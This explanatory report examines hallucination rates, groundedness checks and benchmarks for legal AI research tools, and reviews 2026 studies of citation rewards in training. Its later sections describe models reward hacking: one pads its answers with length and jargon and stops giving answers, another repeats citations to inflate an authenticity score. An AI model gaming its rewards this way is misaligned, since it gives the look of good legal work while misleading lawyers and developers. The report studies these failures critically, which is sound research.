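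A check against the whole document should catch the main error, because Kruger writes on the second page of the opinion that the identification rule "should no longer be followed". The checker doesn't have to read any other case, so this error is easier to detect than the one about *Casey*, where the cited Iowa opinion was older than *Dobbs*.

But giving an ordinary scorer the whole opinion wouldn't be enough. Many scorers mark a claim as supported if they find any passage that supports it, and a longer document gives them more places to find one. To catch the error, the scorer also has to look for text that defeats the claim, and give one sentence on page 2 more weight than several later pages of explanation.

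The checker must also read the overruling narrowly. *Arturo D.* had allowed searches for vehicle registration documents as well, and Kruger noted that this part wasn't at issue in *Lopez*. A program that treated all of *Arturo D.* as bad law would reject statements based on the part that *Lopez* left untouched.

The same problem arose with a statute, Missouri's House Bill 1606. Lexis+ AI stated that a new section of the bill, signed by Governor Parson, "makes" unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. It cited *Byrd v. State of Missouri* (2023), in which the Supreme Court of Missouri struck the bill down. According to Justia's summary of the case, the bill began as a proposal to reduce the financial information that certain counties had to publish. By the time it passed, it also covered homelessness, and the court held that it violated the state constitution's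 rule that a bill must have a single subject.

In the background section of the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the judges write that the new section "sought to" make such camping a misdemeanour. A strict checker might not accept "sought to make" as support for "makes", but a few sentences later the judges record that the governor signed the bill into law, which would satisfy most readers. A passage-level check would therefore probably pass the answer, while a whole-document check should fail it because the case ended with a ruling that the bill was invalid. The checker would need other sources only to learn whether legislators had since passed the ban again in a valid form.

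The court decided *Byrd* on 19 December 2023, and Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024. The tool cited the decision, so it already had access to it, and a more up-to-date collection of sources would not have prevented this error.

A check can catch a false claim when it cites one source and miss it when it cites another. Ask Practical Law AI also gave the researchers an answer saying that the undue burden test applies to abortion regulations, citing three Thomson Reuters articles. All three discuss the end of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. A whole-document check would have caught that answer, but it would have passed the same claim with *Reynolds* as the source.

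### False premises in the question

A question can contain an error that the answer never states. Suppose a lawyer asks where officers may look for a driver's licence under *Arturo D.* A tool could rely on the 2002 opinion and reply that the court approved one search under the driver's seat and another of the glove compartment. The opinion supports both claims, and both accurately describe the 2002 decision. The false assumption that the rule still applies appears only in the question. Grading the claims one by one would therefore miss it, even if the grader checked them for truth as well as support.

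When a tool repeats the question's premise as a claim, a support check can test that claim. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was similar. Anyone who opened the opinion to check its author would have found the mistake.

The tools handled the study's 22 false-premise questions well. Lexis+ AI and AI-Assisted Research often corrected the user, and Ask Practical Law AI usually refused to answer. A question elsewhere in the study, about the time limit for certain whistleblower claims, came from a Supreme Court case that had found the statute ambiguous. Congress had since amended the statute. Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistaken premise and cited the updated text, so retrieval can also supply the later authority that a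 correct answer needs.

Rewarding source support could weaken this behaviour when the best reply has nothing to cite. One of the questions asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels. Probably no judge has written an opinion rejecting that idea. For such questions, Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the tool said it had found no relevant sources. A scorer that rewarded only supported claims might give a higher score to an accurate summary of an irrelevant theft case than to such a refusal.

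### Fabrication and misreading

A good groundedness check should catch many of the documented errors. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a U.S. Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a matter of federal law. The Nebraska opinion doesn't cite the decision. Lexis+ AI described the equity clean-up doctrine but cited a case about the unrelated "clean hands" doctrine, which denies relief to people who have acted in bad faith. A groundedness check should also catch the Westlaw answer that stated the opposite of the holding in *Robers v. United States*, if the model had the relevant passage.

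Catching some misreadings still requires the full text. Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's tool generated the claim that *Reid v. Fargo* does not mention an earlier case about a ship called *The Hesper*. The *Reid* court had expressly relied on that case. An excerpt cannot prove that something is absent from an opinion, and a passage-level check can reject such a claim only if it receives the page with the reference.

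The mix of errors differed between tools. Magesh and colleagues assigned one or more contributing causes to each hallucination:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

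Reasoning errors include misreadings like that of *Bragg*, so a better groundedness check might have helped Westlaw's 2024 tool more than Lexis+ AI. This is only a rough inference because the categories overlap and the researchers couldn't see inside the systems.

Correcting the citation for a fabricated claim can make the claim grounded but leave it wrong. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure under which certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court loses its power to act once they pass. The rule has no such paragraph. Magesh and colleagues traced the idea to a 1996 bankruptcy court opinion that the tool had retrieved, but a 2004 Supreme Court decision probably made that opinion invalid on this point.

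The claim would fail a groundedness check against the rule's text. A model could then raise its score by citing the 1996 opinion instead. The citation would be genuine, but the claim about the deadlines would be as doubtful as before.

### When a flagged citation disappears

Magesh and colleagues suspect that the design of Westlaw's tool explains why it repeatedly relied on overruled or reversed cases without citing them. They hypothesize that the model writes the answer first, and a later step adds citations but leaves out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. A sentence based on a flagged case would then remain in the answer without a citation to that case.

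Their example concerns the equity clean-up doctrine. Courts of equity traditionally granted remedies such as injunctions, and the doctrine lets a court that is hearing an equitable claim also decide related legal claims. Westlaw's tool stated the rule correctly, with a citation. It then added, without a citation, an exception for cases in which the facts behind the equitable claim "fail of establishment", or remain unproven.

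The unusual phrase did appear in a search result below the answer, a June 2003 opinion by a Missouri appeals court. The Missouri Supreme Court rejected that opinion's view of the issue in 2004.

The matching phrase is good evidence that the tool used the 2003 opinion, but it doesn't show why the citation was missing. The citation step might have failed to match the sentence to its source for some unrelated reason, and Magesh and colleagues say only that the tool "may" work as they describe. Thomson Reuters could settle the question from its records. Outsiders could test it indirectly by comparing how often the tool leaves out citations for statements from flagged and unflagged cases.

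If the hypothesis is right, the filter improves the list of citations without improving the law in the answer. Take an invented answer with five claims, each with one citation to a case that supports it. One claim states an overruled rule and cites a flagged case:

| Measure | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to flagged cases | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Claims that some retrieved document supports | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
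| Claims that their own citations support | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| False claims | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A developer who counted flagged citations would no longer see the problem. The supported share would stay at 100%, because the flagged case is still among the retrieved documents. Citation recall would fall, but by the same amount as if a true claim had lost its citation.

The filter leaves the lawyer worse off, because with the citation in place she could have clicked on the case and seen the red flag. Magesh and colleagues call the suspected behaviour dangerous because it makes the claims most likely to be false harder to verify. A safer filter would either send the sentence back for checking whenever it removed the citation or leave the citation visible with its flag.

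Removing flagged cases before the model writes would prevent this error, but it would also discard good law. A case with a red flag may still be sound on other points, as *Arturo D.* was on registration searches when the court decided *Lopez*.

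## What tests of legal research tools have measured

The errors involving *Lopez*, *Byrd* and the other cases came from a test of how often legal research tools answer accurately. Magesh and colleagues ran it in spring 2024 on Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 for comparison. Two later tests scored legal answers separately on more than one quality, so their results give some idea of whether high scores on one quality go with high scores on another. None of the three tests measured how often a tool's documents support a wrong answer.

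### How Magesh and colleagues tested the tools

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before testing the tools. This kept them from choosing questions they already knew the tools would fail. They had tried only one beforehand, a question about the undue burden test. They later reworded a few questions, but leaving those out made little difference to the hallucination rates.

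| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Can private parties bring lawsuits under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit? |
| False premise | 22 | Which Colorado case lets people who represent themselves recover attorney's fees? (The courts there have held the opposite.) |
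| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw's tool between 23 and 27 May. GPT-4 had no documents to search. The researchers instructed it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

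Three legally trained graders scored the responses by hand, with one grader per response. A fourth then graded a random sample of 48 responses without seeing the original grades, and gave the same final label to 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77. That is good agreement for such difficult material, although with only 48 responses the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

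Each response received one of three final labels. A response was accurate if it was correct and cited valid authority for its key claims, incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations, and hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

### The results from spring 2024

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
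| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | 175 |

The journal version has the same rates and the same small inconsistencies as the June 2024 preprint, in which Magesh and colleagues first included Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's accuracy is 42% in the introduction and 41% in the results, and Ask Practical Law AI's accuracy rose from 19% to 20% when the researchers rechecked their grades. With 202 questions, the margins of error on the hallucination rates are five to seven points, so these one-point discrepancies don't matter.

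GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but some of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI, which could search only in-house articles, often gave no answer. When incomplete responses are excluded, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues similarly found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than those from GPT-4.

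Length also affects the comparison. One false statement is enough to make a response count as a hallucination, so a longer response has more chances to fail. If Lexis+ AI made errors at the same rate per word but wrote as much as Westlaw's tool, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%. This calculation is rough, since errors don't fall evenly across a text, but it suggests that length could account for around half of the gap between the two tools. A lawyer might still prefer the shorter answers because they give her fewer claims to check.

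Hallucination rates were only slightly higher for questions specific to a jurisdiction or time than for general research questions, such as those from bar exams. The invented figures used earlier for settled and recently changed law differed much more. However, only 11 of the 202 questions were chosen because a recent appeals court ruling had changed the answer, so the study is a weak test of how tools handle new law.

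### What the vendors claimed and how they replied

Magesh and colleagues designed the study partly to check the vendors' marketing. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, now owned by Thomson Reuters, had written that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. None of the companies had published evidence for these claims.

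Whether the claims were false depends on what "hallucination" means. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined it as a plausible response that is completely false. The LexisNexis claim covers only linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues accept that the links lead to real documents. They object that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. A working link is an even weaker proxy for accuracy than groundedness is, because the linked document doesn't have to support the answer.

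After the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis released a "second generation" of the product. Its announcement said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". LexisNexis thus conceded that answers can be wrong but kept its narrow claim about links. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, so the first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. The company granted access after those results appeared.

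The rates are now more than two years old. Magesh and colleagues say that their results don't apply to the second-generation Lexis+ AI if it behaves differently, and they noticed responses changing during the study, especially from Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The same tool might not come first today.

She also shouldn't read 17% or 33% as the chance that her next answer will be wrong. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research for those, and they don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. The study still refutes the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, because hallucinations on any set of questions are enough to disprove it.

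### What the rates leave out

Magesh and colleagues graded groundedness only for correct answers, so the share of responses that were false but faithful to a source could be anywhere from zero to the full hallucination rate, which is 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's tool. The causes they assigned to the hallucinations narrow this range a little. Multiplying each tool's hallucination rate by the share of its hallucinations that involved inapplicable authority, such as a document from the wrong court or a rule that a court had overruled, gives 6% to 8% of all responses for each of the three tools. Some of these responses may have been true answers with a bad citation, and some faithful errors may have had other causes, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common errors like the *Casey* answer were.

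Filling in the missing cell of the table would not take much work. The researchers have published half of their questions, with the tools' responses and the grades, and have kept the other half private so that future models can't memorise it. The published half should contain about 70 hallucinated responses from the three tools, and someone with legal training could check each one against its cited documents. They would learn more if the vendors also disclosed which excerpts the models had received.

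Even a complete table would not show that training for groundedness caused the errors, because the vendors haven't published how they trained their systems or chose between versions. Comparing the tools with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of rewarding supported answers either, because the tools differ from GPT-4 in their documents and instructions, and possibly in the underlying model. To test that effect, a vendor would have to train two versions of one tool with different rewards and have lawyers grade both.

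### The Vals report

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) scored accuracy and citation quality separately. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, collected 200 questions about U.S. law from law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, along with reference answers and the sources a good answer should cite. It later dropped one question because its wording contained an error. In July 2025, it put the questions to ChatGPT and to the legal research tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a U.S. firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI.

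At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They used three measures:

| Measure | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | A correct answer with no errors and only minor omissions |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | Citations that include those in the model answer |
| Appropriateness | 10% | Clear writing that a lawyer could share at once |

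Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers lost marks partly because their short answers left out elements of the model answer, but fewer of their answers scored zero. They did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, particularly where the answer depended on context or judgement. One question was about sales by a "sponsor" through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as securities law terms, but some of the AI products treated the question as one about real estate.

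Vals AI's figures for individual questions are hard to reconcile with its overall scores. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Taken at face value, those figures would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the overall scores put them only 5 to 9 points ahead.

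Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in Vals AI's results. Vals AI invited the most widely used legal research vendors, but it tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Some vendors that had signed up for the research part of an earlier Vals study opted out when that part became a separate report. Letting vendors opt out probably makes the published scores higher than they would be for the market as a whole, since a vendor that expects a poor result has a reason to withdraw. Vals AI also discloses that one or more participants are its customers.

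The two studies show what testers gain and lose by working with vendors. Vals AI could submit questions automatically through most of the products' APIs, but the market leaders did not take part. Magesh and colleagues had to paste in every question by hand because LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access, but they could publish results that the vendors disliked.

The 80% accuracy typical of the Vals results is 15 points higher than the 65% for Lexis+ AI a year earlier, but the tests used different products, questions and grading, so the difference does not show that legal AI improved by that much. Vals AI awards two of the three points for accuracy to an answer with minor errors, while Magesh and colleagues count an answer with any false statement as a hallucination. Most questions in the Vals test also came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law", which gave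 the tools some information they would otherwise have had to work out.

### Whether accuracy and authority rank systems alike

Authoritativeness is closer to the legal sense of "grounded" than to the computer-science sense, because the cited law has to be relevant and valid. One might therefore expect it to track accuracy closely. In the Vals results, the two measures agree on the best product, since Counsel Stack came first on both, but they disagree about how ChatGPT compares with the legal tools:

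| | Three legal AI tools | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% to 81%, average 80% | 80% |
| Authoritativeness | 6 points higher on average | 6 points lower |
| Types of question with higher average accuracy | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 (1 tied) |
| Types of question with higher average authoritativeness | 9 of 10, counting any ties | 1 of 10 |

ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal tools, on average, on five types of question but more authoritative on only one. On at least four types, then, the legal tools cited sources that were at least as good but gave less accurate answers. A firm choosing on citations alone would have picked the less accurate option for those questions. The differences may be small, and with only four products and an average of about 20 questions per type, a ranking can easily change by chance.

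ChatGPT's one advantage in authoritativeness was on questions that needed the latest information. It searches the web by default, while legal tools often search only their own databases to make their sources more reliable. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, current as of March 2025, named Colorado, Maryland and New York, and noted that Colorado's law would end on 1 July. Vals AI collected the responses in July. ChatGPT correctly named two states with laws still in force, but it cited an article instead of the laws themselves. The legal tools missed at least one of the states, and none of them mentioned Colorado or the repeal of its law.

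When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or statute, it sometimes answered from memory. The evaluators gave these answers partial credit, but the answers would not have earned it if they had been scored on groundedness.

The weighted total can hide a conflict between the two measures. The scoring guidance allows an answer two of the three points for authoritativeness if it cites law that has been "amended or superseded". If evaluators applied this to the *Casey* answer from Lexis+ AI, it would score zero for accuracy but could get two-thirds of the marks for authoritativeness and full marks for writing, a total of 37%. A correct, well-written answer with no citations would score 60%. The guidance also requires valid sources to still be good law, so stricter evaluators might give the *Casey* answer less. Either way, a developer who used the total to choose between versions would be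 rewarding some wrong answers.

### Relevancy and correctness in Colombian law

Most tests of legal AI have used American law, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions, 305 of them multiple choice and 737 requiring a written answer. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. The models had no access to documents or the internet, so the test covers language models alone, not complete research tools.

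Answer relevancy is a model's rating of how directly a written answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true. Answer correctness is mainly a rating of how well the answer's claims match those in an expert's reference answer, averaged over two judge models. Both range from 0 to 1.

Across all 11,055 written answers, relevancy and correctness had a Spearman correlation of 0.08. This statistic is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Relevancy therefore gave almost no information about which answers were correct. For the 15 models' average scores, the correlation was −0.46, which suggests that models with higher relevancy scores were less often correct, but with so few models this result could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

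The two models with the highest correctness and the two with the highest relevancy were all different:

| Model | Correctness | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.451 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.447 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.340 | 0.824 |
| Nova Lite 1.0 | 0.309 | 0.811 |

Relevancy differs from groundedness, because an answer can address a question directly without relying on any source, and an answer that copies an irrelevant passage is grounded but not relevant. The benchmark did not measure faithfulness to supplied documents, because the models received none. The result shows that a relevancy score, which software can compute without legal knowledge, is a poor proxy for legal correctness, though groundedness might be a better or worse one.

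There are two reasons to be cautious about the low correlation. First, almost all the answers were highly relevant, so the relevance scores varied too little to separate good answers from bad ones, although they might still identify an answer that ignores the question. Second, the correctness score is imperfect because models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.78 across models), probably because a longer answer has more chances to match the reference. A correctness score of 0.45 is an average degree of agreement with the reference, not the percentage of answers that were right.

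Manrique and colleagues checked the ranking by having a separate judge, GPT-5.4, score answers to 350 of the questions against a detailed rubric. A legal expert and two students then scored 323 of those answers without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 and the people ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88, but GPT-5.4 was much harsher. It rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, compared with the people's 41.8%. GPT-4o had erred toward leniency when it judged support for the TREC search evaluations, so developers can't correct for a model's bias without first measuring it on the same task.

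### Citations from memory

The rubric judge also checked 5,140 citations to specific legal provisions. It classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as citing a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as citing a provision that doesn't exist. When the legal team checked the citations one by one, they agreed with the judge for 91% of the answers on whether any citation was wrong or invented.

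Wrong citations were almost thirty times as common as invented ones, even though the models could not retrieve real documents. Checking only whether a provision exists would have caught very few of the errors. Comparing each answer with the text of the provision it cited would have caught many more, which is a good argument for checking support.

Citation accuracy ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 also had the highest correctness score, and Nemotron had the third lowest. At least at these extremes, models that cite the right provision more often also answer correctly more often, as one would expect if both tasks require the same legal knowledge. GPT-5.4 judged its own citations, but the legal team found that it was harsher on its own answers than on other models' answers, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its lead.

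### Cheaper stand-ins for expert grading

Across models, multiple-choice accuracy predicted the correctness of written answers much better than relevancy did. Its correlation with correctness was 0.94, so a developer could use it to decide which models to examine more closely. It is a poor measure of a model's absolute reliability, because choosing the right option is easier than writing a correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 90.5% of the time, but its written answers scored only 0.447. The correlations also come from comparing existing models, and training a model directly on multiple-choice questions might not improve its written answers to the same extent.

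Agreement between models was less useful. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model got right, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Because the models often make the same mistakes, a developer who rewarded answers for matching the consensus would reinforce some of those mistakes.

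Manrique and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which 16 American law professors compared short answers by language models with answers by other professors, without knowing which was which. The 16 professors preferred the models' answers. Preference is another proxy, though experts' preferences are better informed.

### Errors that reach the courts

Court records offer evidence from actual use. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which court submissions prepared with AI contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. In the first widely publicised case, in 2023, a New York lawyer cited cases invented by ChatGPT. By May 2024, more than 25 U.S. federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

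The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many submissions lawyers prepare with AI. The count also depends on someone noticing and reporting the error. Outdated cases are harder to spot than invented ones, so court reports probably miss most errors like the *Casey* answer. Judges and opposing lawyers may also mistake such an AI error for an ordinary research mistake.

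## Citation and grounding rewards in legal models

In 2026, several research groups described experiments in training small legal models to cite or follow sources. Their training criteria range from counting anything that looks like a citation to judging whether the supplied passages support an answer.

### Rewarding text that looks legal

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on a poor reward to see what would happen. They used Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. One task is to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. They prompted the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

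The reward for a response was

reward = 1.0*C* + 0.7*J* + 0.3*L*

*C* is the number of citations, *J* the number of legal jargon terms and *L* the number of words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at three. The formula doesn't account for whether the response is correct or even contains an answer.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. A response that said only "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1, well below the average, even when it was right.

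Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 other questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among responses with an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal jargon terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

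Wrong answers fell from 40% of responses to under 4% because the trained model rarely gave any answer. A developer who tracked only errors would have seen a large improvement.

In one example, the correct answer to a question about a consumer contract was yes. Before training, the model responded only "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words about the severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if a court strikes out one part, and never answered the question. This response contained no citations and none of the counted jargon, so its higher reward came from its length.

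### Abstention or a cut-off

Sahoo and Shenk call this behaviour strategic abstention. They argue that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under any reward that measures only surface features and doesn't penalise a missing answer. Their proof assumes that a model can write equally long and jargon-filled text with or without an answer at the end. Under that assumption, however, a long essay that ends in "Answer: Yes" gets the same reward as the same essay without it. The proof therefore shows that long responses get a higher reward than short ones and that leaving out the answer doesn't lower the reward, but not that leaving it out raises the reward.

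The 256-token limit on responses could also explain the missing answers. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within the limit, and the average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250 during training. The prompt required the answer to come last, so a response cut off at the limit lost its answer.

Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or reached its length limit before it could answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle this. The model hacked the reward either way, but the word "strategic" is accurate only if it learned to avoid committing itself.

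The 65.7% accuracy among answered questions is weak evidence that the model could still reason as well as before. It is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five. Sahoo and Shenk also trained only one model, once, with one set of reward weights.

In the second half of training, the average response earned about 1.0 from its surface features, compared with −1.1 for a bare "Answer: Yes". Adding a reward for correct answers would therefore help only if it exceeded about 2.1. Otherwise, a short correct response would not outscore a long one that never answers.

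### Why the citation count rose

Citations per response rose about tenfold because the reward counted them and gave them the largest weight. Response length had the smallest weight but changed even more relative to its normal variation, probably because a model can easily add words to any response.

A higher count doesn't mean that the citations were real or relevant. Sahoo and Shenk also ran a structural check, which tests whether a citation has a plausible form. A case name passes if each party's name has at least three characters. A citation to a published volume of decisions passes if it names a known American series and has a plausible volume, page and year. On the smaller set of questions, a program found 12 case names, 8 of them distinct, in the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed.

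Passing such a check is almost no evidence that a case exists, and an odd name doesn't prove fabrication, because the program kept only one word for each party. It shortened *United States v. Scott* to "States v. Scott", and "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, a famous decision on jurisdiction. "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*, and "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk don't call any of these names fabricated, because someone would first have to read the full responses and look up the cases in a database.

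One recommendation is to reward only citations that a case-law database can confirm. A related reward for Chinese statutes shows that a model can still exploit this kind of check.

### Rewarding statutes that exist

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2.7 million examples based on Chinese court documents. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning between each question and answer. They then used reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. The primary rewards used the same measures as the final evaluation, such as accuracy. Six auxiliary rewards covered the format, style and legal content of the response.

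One of the six was for statute authenticity. A program extracts the name, number and quoted text of every statute the model cites in its reasoning, then searches a database for the official provision with the most similar text. The citation counts as authentic if the name and number match and the quoted words appear in the official text. The reward is

authenticity reward = authentic citations ÷ all citations

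or zero if there are no citations. The program counts a statute again each time the model cites it, which makes the ratio easy to raise. Suppose that a response has ten citations and eight are authentic:

| Change to the response | Authentic citations | All citations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Repeat one authentic citation ten times | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Add ten real but irrelevant provisions | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |
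| Remove the two false citations | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |

The repetitions do not improve the answer, and both false citations remain. Removing the false citations would earn a higher reward, but the model would first have to identify them. Counting each provision only once would stop the repetition, but the model could still add irrelevant provisions.

### A higher reward without better law

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model would exploit the reward. They started two training runs from the same fine-tuned model, using the primary rewards and authenticity as the only auxiliary reward. One run used GRPO, with the authenticity reward on throughout. The other used their own method, LABPO, which can switch that reward off.

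LABPO tests the model every 100 steps on a separate set of legal questions. If its best score has barely improved over the last four tests, LABPO drops the auxiliary reward and returns the model to its best earlier version. The law score in the table compares the set of provisions the model applied in each case with the correct set:

| Training | Law score | Authenticity reward | Citations per response | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
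|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| GRPO, reward always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| LABPO, reward switched off | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

GRPO raised the authenticity reward by 0.39 but the law score by only 0.002. Its responses had almost four times as many citations, mostly because the model kept repeating itself. LABPO had a lower authenticity reward than GRPO but a higher law score.

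Repetition probably explains most of the increase in the reward, but not all of it. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 3.18 citations per response with a reward of 0.542, which implies about 1.5 inauthentic citations per response. If that number had stayed the same while the total rose to 12.46, the reward would have reached only about 0.88, so the model probably also made slightly fewer inauthentic citations. These estimates are rough because the published reward is an average of ratios and includes zeros for responses with no citations.

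The lead of 0.012 in the law score is small, and Hu and colleagues give no margin of error. LABPO also had the advantage of using scores on real legal tasks to decide when to stop. A developer with only the authenticity reward would lack those scores and would see GRPO as the clear winner.

The full experiment with all six auxiliary rewards had a similar result. On ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases, the average score was 0.767 with every reward kept on, 0.768 with the primary rewards alone, and 0.779 with LABPO. Fine-tuning had already raised the score from 0.641 to 0.767, so reinforcement learning contributed little of the total gain.

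### When the database is incomplete

A check for authenticity can also wrongly reject real law. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, studied citation grounding, the share of a response's statute citations that appear in a graph linking Ukrainian court decisions to the statutes they cite. The measure checks only whether some court has cited the provision and, despite its name, doesn't compare any claim with a document.

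Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 legal questions and scored their responses against two versions of the graph. The version from May 2026 contained about 467,000 records of a decision citing a statute. A version built about ten weeks later, after more decisions had been collected, contained 331 million. The responses were identical, but their scores were not:

| Model | Score with the smaller graph | Score with the larger graph |
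|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 99.7% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 82.2% | 99.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 79.1% | 98.9% |

With the smaller graph, the models seemed to have invented 15% to 21% of their citations, but with the larger one, the figure was about 1% or less.

The smaller graph mainly measured how often courts cite a provision. If a graph includes each record with probability *p*, a provision that courts have cited *k* times appears in it with probability

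1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For the smaller graph, *p* is about 0.0014. A provision with 100 citations in the full data would have a 13% chance of appearing, while one with 5,000 would almost certainly appear. Real collection isn't random in this way, since each decision brings in several citations together. Even so, the formula predicted the scores from the smaller graph with an average error of only 1.8 percentage points.

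A separate registry of statutes confirmed that the larger graph was more accurate. Ovcharov looked up 54 citations that the smaller graph had rejected, all from a fifth system that used retrieval, and every one was a real provision. The larger graph rejected only four of 1,108 different citations. Two were fabrications, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no collected decision had cited. The fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code, may have been repealed, but Ovcharov couldn't determine this from the registry.

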